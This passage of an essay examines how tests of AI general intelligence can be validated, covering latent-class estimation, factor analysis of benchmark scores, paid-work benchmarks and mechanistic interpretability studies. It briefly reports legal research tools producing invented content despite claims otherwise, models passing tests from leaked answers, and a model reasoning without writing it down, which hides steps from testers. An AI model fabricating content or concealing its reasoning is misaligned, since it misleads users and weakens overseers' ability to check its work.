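- Passes only test 1: θh₁(1 − h₂) + (1 − θ)f₁(1 − f₂)
- Passes only test 2: θ(1 − h₁)h₂ + (1 − θ)(1 − f₁)f₂
- Passes neither: θ(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + (1 − θ)(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

The tester can observe all four frequencies, but they add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. That gives three equations, which aren't enough to solve for five unknowns (θ and the four error rates). A second population with a different θ adds three more equations. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, it adds only one unknown, its own θ, so there are six equations for six unknowns.

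Hui and Walter's example used two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, on people from a school district and from a sanatorium.

| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

From these eight counts they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis. They estimated false positive rates of 0.7% for the Mantoux test and 1.6% for the Tine test, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, respectively. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by laboratory culture, and found that the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. These results agree well with the estimated rates of missed cases, but they don't check the false positive rates.

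The method has since spread to other fields. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) adapts it to machine-learning programs that sort unlabelled data into two classes. Applying it to intelligence tests would mean giving two tests to two large groups of AI systems and counting the four results in each group. Both assumptions would then be hard to defend.

Independence means that once we know whether a system really has general intelligence, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on the other. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* reports that it often fails because many tests measure similar things. It would also fail if a model's training data included the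 answers to both tests. The model would then pass both without general intelligence, and the two false positives would have the same cause.

An invented example shows how large an error this can cause. Suppose two tests each have a hit rate of 90%, and that among systems without general intelligence, 20% have seen the answers to both tests and pass both. The other 80% have an independent 10% chance of passing each test. Each test's actual false positive rate is therefore 28%. An evaluator then gives both tests to two groups, one in which 10% of systems have general intelligence and one in which 50% do, and uses the results to solve Hui and Walter's equations.

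| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of each test | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate of each test | 28% | 7% |
| Share with general intelligence, first group | 10% | 33% |
| Share with general intelligence, second group | 50% | 63% |

The equations count most of the systems that saw the answers as intelligent, because those systems pass both tests, just as intelligent ones usually do. A tester who believed the estimate would think that a pass multiplies the odds of general intelligence by about 13, when it really multiplies them by about 3. The tester couldn't detect this error from the data. Slote and Lee suggest checking independence by testing how well the model fits, but a model with six unknowns can fit six frequencies perfectly, as it does here.

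Adding a third test may not help if the answers to two of the three have leaked. Those two would agree unusually often and so look more accurate than they are, while the third would look worse. This is another reason to combine very different tests, whose answers are unlikely to leak together.

Hui and Walter's assumption of equal error rates conflicts with what doctors have learned about spectrum bias. Their method needs two groups with very different shares of general intelligence, such as models from 2023 and models from 2026, but such groups are likely to differ in other ways too. The newer models without general intelligence would probably be closer to having it, and their developers would have had longer to prepare them for well-known tests, so the false positive rate would be higher among them. The method also needs a large sample. Hui and Walter had nearly 1,900 people, but there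 are far fewer leading AI models, and many of those are closely related.

Even if both assumptions held, someone would have to interpret the result. The equations have a second solution that fits exactly as well, with the ill and healthy groups swapped. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than guessing. The method infers a hidden division into two groups that would explain why the tests agree, but it doesn't identify what distinguishes the groups. In the tuberculosis study, the patients with proven infections gave good reason to think it was tuberculosis. With AI systems, the division might be between those with general intelligence and those without, or only between large and small models.

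## Do scores on many tests point to one general ability?

Psychologists also had to validate intelligence tests without an agreed set of right answers. They judge a test largely by how its scores relate to other scores and to what people do outside the test, and they look for four kinds of evidence.

- The questions should cover everything that belongs to the quality. A test of general intelligence made up only of number series fails here, however good the series are.
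- The scores should agree with other measures of the same quality.
- The scores should not agree too closely with measures of something else. If a reasoning test ranks people almost exactly as a reading test does, it may be testing reading.
- The scores should predict outcomes outside the test, such as success at school or at work.

Psychologists call these content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity. Many AI benchmarks come with little evidence for any of them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About 35% compared the results with a similar benchmark, 31% compared them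 with a more realistic setting, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

Of the benchmarks, 27% relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well the model will handle harder numbers.

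### Correlation or cause

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked what testers should do when no available standard is good enough to check a test against. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or how much the students care about academic success.

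More findings can separate the two explanations. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense each student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety test, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A theory of anxiety predicts this pattern, but the rival explanation doesn't. Psychologists call the relations that a theory predicts for a construct its nomological network, and a test gains support as more of these relations are found to hold.

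No measure in the network has to be the standard for judging all the others. Psychologists first valued Binet's early intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. But by 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that the child is stupid, psychologists should normally trust the test and ask what misled the teachers.

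Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), object that correlations don't make a test valid. By their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

Newer models are usually better, so a model's release date correlates with most benchmarks and helps predict how useful the model will be. But if a company delayed releasing a finished model for a year, the model would have a later release date and no more ability. The date doesn't measure ability by Borsboom's definition, because ability doesn't cause it. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl can also reject the date as a measure, but only after finding a prediction that it fails, such as that a delayed model will be more capable.

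Under the causal definition, a machine's inner workings matter for every black-box test. If a machine got its score by finding the answers online, the test did not measure its intelligence, whatever the correlations. But the definition doesn't require testers to know the mechanism before relying on a test, since a test can meet the definition without anyone knowing that it does. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the causal account as compatible with the view that validity depends on the argument for interpreting a score in a certain way. The causal account defines a valid test, while the argument-based view is about how people can justify relying on one.

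### How to infer a single factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying variable, the general factor or g, explains this. Factor analysis is the mathematical method for finding such variables.

In the simplest model, each score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the general factor and one that is specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings.

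Suppose three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and call their loadings a, b and c. Then:

a × b = 0.72

a × c = 0.63

b × c = 0.56

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so a is 0.9. Then b is 0.8 and c is 0.7. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81%, 64% and 49% for the three tests.

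Three equations with three unknowns usually have a solution, so the perfect fit is not evidence for a single factor. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute, because four loadings must then explain six correlations. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.6, its correlations with the others must be 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. If it instead correlated at 0.1 with the first test and 0.5 with the third, no single factor could explain the results.

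Human test scores fit the idea of one general ability fairly well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. General factors calculated from separately designed sets of tests also correlate with each other at more than 0.95.

But even a good fit doesn't show what the factor is. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could be correlated because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose people have some mixture of 10,000 unrelated skills, and the three tests above draw on random selections of 8,100, 6,400 and 4,900 of them. The first two tests will share about 5,184 skills. Their correlation is this number divided by the square root of 8,100 × 6,400, or 0.72. The other two correlations are 0.63 and 0.56.

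A single general ability would produce the same correlations, but this imaginary mind doesn't have one. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because their scores would fit a single factor too. Other psychologists have suggested that abilities are correlated because they help each other develop. For example, reading improves vocabulary, which makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Many critics accept that psychometric g exists but deny that psychological g does.

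The factor also describes differences between individuals, which may reveal little about how any one of them works. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that conclusions about causes within a person require a model of processes within that person. If every car in a race had the same engine, differences in lap times would come from the tyres and drivers, and analysing those differences would not reveal that cars have engines.

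For similar reasons, a strong general factor doesn't show that any of the systems tested has general intelligence. A group of very weak programs would produce one if some did slightly better than others on every test.

### What language models have in common

Language models' test scores show a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 between scores on twelve tests across 591 models, as summarised in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a far larger share than in people.

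Krakauer gives several reasons to expect a high figure. Later models do better than early ones on most tests, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations between scores on different tests. Developers also train their models on much the same text from the internet and try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, add that validating one benchmark by its agreement with others is circular. They imagine researchers who announce a new test of general intelligence, "IntelliBench", and show that models with high scores on other benchmarks do well on it. If those benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either. All of them might instead measure pre-training compute, the amount of calculation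 in a model's main training run, which depends on the model's size and the amount of training data.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. Zhu reports that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac had a correlation of about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters. Zhu also describes a study in which Ryan Kearns adjusted benchmark scores for the effects of scale, and the average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Scale therefore explains part of the agreement between scores, but much of that agreement remains after the adjustment.

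Compute and intelligence could both be part of the explanation for high scores, just as practice improves pianists' playing by making them more skilful. More training could produce more general ability, which then raises every score. It could also produce thousands of separate skills that all improve together, much as in Thomson's theory. Scores would be correlated either way, so showing that the factor rises with compute doesn't settle whether models have a general ability.

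The factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. By then developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A second dimension seemed to separate this kind of problem-solving from recall, though Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this.

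Krakauer seems mistaken to think that claims of AI approaching general intelligence should be claims about these correlations, with one component increasingly explaining performance on every task. The general factor indicates whether abilities vary together, but general intelligence depends on how many abilities a system has and how good they are. If every new model could do every task, all their scores would be close to the maximum, leaving almost no differences to correlate.

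### Two checks that disagree

Zhu investigated whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that academic benchmarks miss. The data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 96 configurations of leading models, including some models at more than one effort setting. All had scores on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate professional work or multi-step computer tasks. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses before analysing the scores.

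Zhu first checked for separate factors. In an analysis that allowed for three, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. Adjusting every score for release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to show that the reduction was real. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, so they seemed to measure much the same thing as the others.

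For the second check, Zhu hid the scores on one work benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven. A model's average score explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%, so the average left out some useful information. But the three factors had no advantage when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Three factors also improved the predictions for most of the academic benchmarks, so the information the average left out was not specific to paid work.

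The two results are compatible, because a second ability can be too weak to stand out as a factor among 96 configurations and still improve predictions slightly. The separate scores are therefore useful alongside the average when choosing a model. As evidence of general intelligence, the result is ambiguous. One number captures most of the differences between current models, but much of that variation reflects how new the models are. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, which removes most of that effect.

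### Scoring machines on a theory of human abilities

These studies mostly use whichever tests were popular. *A Definition of AGI* instead starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century of factor analysis. Hendrycks and his co-authors took ten broad abilities from it and weighted each at 10%.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
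|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The project page of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the scores are for much older systems than the ones people now argue about.

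Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend reporting the whole profile because the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and would then be unable to retain anything it learned. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by combining the ten scores using an exponent that determines how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is zero because one of the scores is zero. Factor analysis can't show which figure to use, because the choice depends on whether a system with no long-term memory can be 57% of the way to general intelligence.

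Nor is it clear that the human map fits machines. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. They use a standard equation for the score on a test item:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the person's level of the quality, λ is the item's loading, α is the item's baseline and ε is everything else that affects the score. Before comparing people with machines, testers should check that a person and a machine with the same ξ are equally likely to get any given score on the item. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance.

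Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program shows how it can fail, since skill at number series is a sign of wider ability in people but not in a program with a routine for solving them. Testers can look for such failures by estimating α and λ separately from people's answers and models' answers and comparing the results. Sühr and colleagues did this for a personality test and found that the loadings differed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the adapted intelligence items measure the same property in machines, which validating the items on people cannot answer.

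Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop new tests for AI systems instead of giving them human ones. That conclusion is too sweeping if the human tests serve only as a list of things people can do. A system that did everything on a long enough list would have matched the range of human abilities, however it did so. The objection is much stronger when a few items stand in for a wide range of abilities, which works only if those items are related to the other abilities in machines as they are in people.

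### From test questions to paid work

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that adding subjects to a test makes it cover more topics but doesn't necessarily let it show more about other kinds of tasks. We would expect high scores in law, mathematics and programming from a model with general ability, but also from one that is good at short, self-contained questions of a familiar kind. Both explanations predict the same results on the test but different results on messy tasks that take days. More short questions can't show which explanation is right, so the tester has to change the conditions or try the messy tasks.

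Reynolds also shows that two good studies may not support a conclusion that seems to follow from them. In one of his invented examples, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the examiner supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos from a product that searches for its own sources. These results don't show that the checked memos are reliable, because neither study tested for missing cases. If the product overlooks an important case in 20% of its searches, a fifth of the memos will still be defective.

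In a test of two legal research tools, each produced invented content on more than 17% of queries. Their sellers had advertised them as free of such content because they drew on trusted databases.

The most direct evidence about work comes from giving models real jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents freelance projects someone paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

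Benchmark scores rose quickly over the same thirteen months, so they broadly predicted this improvement. This is weak evidence that they are valid, because anything that rises with release date would have predicted it too. A better check is whether a benchmark can predict how models released within a few months of each other rank on the projects. A high benchmark score doesn't imply a similarly high success rate on the projects. GPT-6 Astra, in its best setup, got nearly everything right on ARC-AGI-3 but fell short of the professionals on about four projects in five.

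That failure doesn't show that Astra lacks general intelligence, because most well-educated adults would also fail at professional projects outside their own trade. *A Definition of AGI* excludes specialised, economically valuable know-how for this reason, and Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A high score on the index would be more informative than a low one, because a narrow system would struggle to satisfy many different clients. However, developers can prepare for the index, as they can for other benchmarks.

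Employers can often avoid this question. Reynolds points out that a law firm can test a product on a sample of its own requests and have its own lawyers check the results. If the product does well, the firm has good reason to use it for similar requests. It doesn't need to decide whether the underlying model has general legal ability, let alone general intelligence.

### Perhaps there is no single thing to detect

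*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that we stop trying to measure intelligence. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and AI have never agreed on what it is, and it may be a family of loosely related abilities grouped under one name. The paper also compares models' scores on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. The model with the higher score does not always have the higher rating. This is weak evidence, since people's preferences also depend on tone and style.

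They separate three assumptions that often go together. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks, stability that some fixed set of tasks will always represent what matters, and realism that a real quality called intelligence explains the successes. In their example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises for all three sports, another for only the first two, and the third tries to give the robot "athletic intelligence". The first can succeed without believing that athletic intelligence exists. Aiming for breadth therefore doesn't require belief in a hidden quality, though the example doesn't show that no such quality exists.

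Dhar and colleagues propose to measure generality itself. They start with a system's average performance over a specified range of tasks. Because an average can hide large differences, they also arrange the tasks by difficulty and calculate S, the spread of the difficulties at which the system succeeds. Their measure of generality is 1/S.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to 5 and none above it, while another solves half of the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but the first has half the spread, so it scores twice as high for generality. This makes some sense, because a user can predict which tasks the first system will solve. But a system that solved only the very easiest tasks would score higher than either, and one that solved every task would score lower than either. The measure reflects how predictable a system is, and it reveals little about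 breadth unless testers also report the difficulty of the tasks the system can solve.

Someone also has to choose the tasks and decide how difficult each one is. A system could be very general across office tasks and fail at everything else. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing tasks by including every environment a computer could simulate, but nobody can calculate their formula.

How serious these doubts are depends on what makes a test valid. By Borsboom's causal definition, if general intelligence doesn't exist as a single attribute, no test can validly measure it. But if general intelligence means a wide range of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks, it doesn't have to be a single attribute. A company might reasonably call an applicant healthy after checking the heart, lungs and eyesight, without assuming that one hidden quantity makes them all work.

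If one ability lies behind a system's successes, testers have a reason to expect the system to succeed on tasks they haven't tried. They lose that reason if the successes come from many separate skills, because each new task may need a skill that the system lacks. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a score on a sample of questions justifies a conclusion about the rest of the population only if the questions are independent of the model, drawn at random from that population, and numerous enough. Testers can meet these conditions for a defined set of tasks, such as a firm's legal requests, but they can't draw a random sample of tasks that nobody has thought of yet. To draw a conclusion about those tasks, they need some other reason to think that whatever produced the earlier successes will work again.

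## What looking inside the machine adds

One such reason would be knowing how the system produced its earlier successes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by using a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what computation it performs. Their clearest results come from networks far smaller than the ones people argue about, but some of these results show that a network can score well without having the ability its score suggests.

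### Good predictions without the law behind them

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, and his laws also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's laws.

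Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. It predicted the rest poorly.

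To find out what law the network was in effect using, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

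The comparison is a little unfair, because the orbits may not have contained everything the network needed. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, but it does affect the force on the planet. This doesn't explain why three of the formulas leave out distance, which the orbits do reveal. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, says the reason for the failure remained unclear. Another team had recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its network had Newton's laws of motion built in.

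Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general method, the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways and not others when it has only a few examples. In the board game Othello, the probe works like this:

1. The tester specifies what a player who understood the game would keep track of, in this case the position on the board.
2. The tester invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on the board, by giving every possible board a 0 or a 1 at random.
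3. For each task, the tester fine-tunes the network on a few examples and records its answers for other games.
4. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the network should give them the same answer. If they lead to different boards, its answers should often differ.

A transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on 20 million games of Othello learned to suggest legal moves about 90% of the time. On the probe, it scored 0.703 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, while a network that had never seen a game of Othello scored 0.708. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It seemed to have learned about as much of the board as it needed to suggest legal moves.

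They did all of this without reading the networks' weights. They had considered reading them, but large networks are hard to understand from the inside, and what researchers find there may not match how a network behaves on new data. The tester needs permission to retrain the machine but doesn't need to know how it works. Their results are a good reason to distrust a high score on the task a system was trained for, but not to distrust behavioural evidence in general, because the networks' behaviour on new tasks revealed their failings.

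### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same behaviour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which of 15 should be parents of the next generation. A small network draws each image by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The finished image therefore shows the network's output for every possible input.

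Kumar and colleagues chose a network that draws a skull. They took a second network with the same layout but random starting weights and trained it in the usual way, by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors, until it drew an effectively identical skull. A tester who could only enter coordinates and see the resulting colours could not tell the two networks apart.

Each neuron also responds to every pixel, so its activity makes an image too. In the Picbreeder network, left and right match from an early layer, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the images are a disorganised patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, whose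 skull they call an imposter, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions.

Block imagined two systems that behave alike in every situation, only one of them intelligent. These networks are a real example of two systems that behave alike, although neither is a look-up table and nobody would call either intelligent. They differ in how well they could serve as a starting point for something new, such as a skull with a different expression. General intelligence includes the ability to learn, so this difference matters. But a tester could also detect it from behaviour, by having both networks learn to draw a second skull and seeing which needed fewer examples.

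Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same kind of disorganisation, with several unconnected routines doing a job that one could do. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese, although the kind of object shouldn't affect the sum. Six trials on a model from 2020 are weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues accept that such symptoms can disappear as models grow, but argue that the disorganisation could still be there underneath. If it never affects what a model does or how well it learns, it is hard to see why it should count against the model's intelligence.

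### A circuit that adds

Inspection can also show that a network has found a general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They used the numbers from 0 to 112, returning to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the rest right too. The researchers worked out that it was using the following method.

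1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes ak/113 of a full turn.
2. It adds the two angles. A full turn leads back to the start, so the numbers wrap around automatically.
3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle for c and takes the cosine of what is left, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

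It needs several frequencies because a single frequency doesn't separate the answers clearly. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, which scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one totals about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues looked for several kinds of evidence that the network adds this way. Its weights and activity repeat at the same few frequencies throughout. The cosine formula accounts for 95% of the variation in its outputs, and when they replaced those outputs with the formula's values, the network's already tiny error got smaller.

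The most convincing evidence came from removing parts of the computation. The network did no better than guessing without the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before without the other 95%. These experiments rule out the possibility that the key frequencies were present but unused. They also rule out that the network still relied on memorised pairs, since removing the other frequencies would then have ruined its answers.

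Nanda and colleagues could also follow the method as it developed. The network first memorised its training pairs, then built the rotation method alongside them, and finally lost the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers interfered with the general method until that last stage. So for part of the training, the network contained a general method but still failed on new pairs. A black-box test at that point would have suggested that it had only memorised its training pairs.

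By the end of training, a black-box test showed that the network wasn't looking up its answers, because it got nearly all of about 8,900 unseen pairs right. Inspection showed how the network adds, and also the limit of its skill. The network has no symbol for any number above 112, and wrapping around is part of how it adds, so it can't do ordinary addition. In this case, a tester can be certain without running a test that the skill won't carry over to a neighbouring task.

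### Which mechanisms are intelligent?

Inspecting a system's internals can settle some specific questions, such as whether it looked up a particular answer, or whether it uses the same mechanism for two tasks and so is likely to manage a third. Anyone who read the code of Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program would have known which types of question it would fail.

It is much harder to see how inspection could show that a machine has general intelligence. An inspector would first have to know which mechanisms produce general intelligence, but so far people have identified intelligent things by what they do. Nanda and colleagues could recognise a correct method of addition because mathematicians already know what makes one correct, but nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence.

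*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Nanda's network as changing "from rote memorization to principled understanding". That seems a fair description of how the network adds, but it can't do anything else. If researchers found thousands of such circuits in a larger model, they would still have to decide whether the collection amounted to general intelligence. The obvious way would be to see how many unfamiliar tasks the model could handle, which is the purpose of black-box tests.

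Comparing the machine with a brain doesn't avoid this problem. Nobody has a complete description of the brain, and even that would cover only one way of being intelligent. It wouldn't show which features are essential and which are accidents of human evolution. Networks can learn even modular addition in more than one way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers who changed the training settings got networks with a different circuit, which they named the Pizza to distinguish it from Nanda's, the Clock. An unfamiliar mechanism is therefore poor evidence that a machine isn't intelligent.

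Ruling out look-up and shortcuts doesn't seem to require a full theory. A teacher who finds the answers written on a pupil's sleeve can disregard the exam result without knowing how learning works. In the detector example, a pass on a test with a false positive rate of 10% raised a 1% chance of general intelligence to about 9%. Suppose that eight in ten of those false positives come from stored answers, and that inspection catches nine in ten of these without ever rejecting a machine that has general intelligence. The false positive rate would fall to 2.8%, and a pass followed by a clean inspection would raise the chance from 1% to about 26%, or from 50% to 97%.

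In this example, most of the remaining false positives come from shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. Finding a shortcut is good evidence that a pass is a false positive, but failing to find one in a very large network may only mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place. Inspection used this way supplements the test, because the evidence that the machine has any ability still comes from its answers.

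As Moor pointed out, we judge people intelligent without inspecting their brains, so inspection can't be a general requirement. The case for inspecting a machine is strongest when it passes an old, well-known test and weakest when it succeeds at something nobody had done before.

### How much researchers could read in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models completely, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

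One of Lindsey's reasons, that newer language models do more of their thinking without writing it down, also matters for testing intelligence. People often read a model's written reasoning to learn how it reached an answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it does write may leave out the steps a tester most wants to check.

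Tools that turn a model's internal activity into words have made more progress, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Suppose a tester asks for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. If "France" shows up inside the model before it answers "the euro", the model probably identified the country first and then its currency, rather than recalling an answer to the whole question. To confirm this, the tester would have to replace "France" inside the model with a country that uses a different currency and see whether the answer changed to match.

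In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much more optimistic argument. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they have more concepts than neurons. Their most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape they share.

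In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand another 2–4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one includes and what one counts as a single job.

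Later work supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model that read a description could distinguish passages the neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting responses is a better check than asking whether a description sounds plausible. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, concede that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

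Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a complete account of a model may still be far off, because each answer depends on many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to predict nearly as well as they normally do. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could read 286,000 labels, even accurate ones, and see how the model produced its next word, though software might eventually summarise them.

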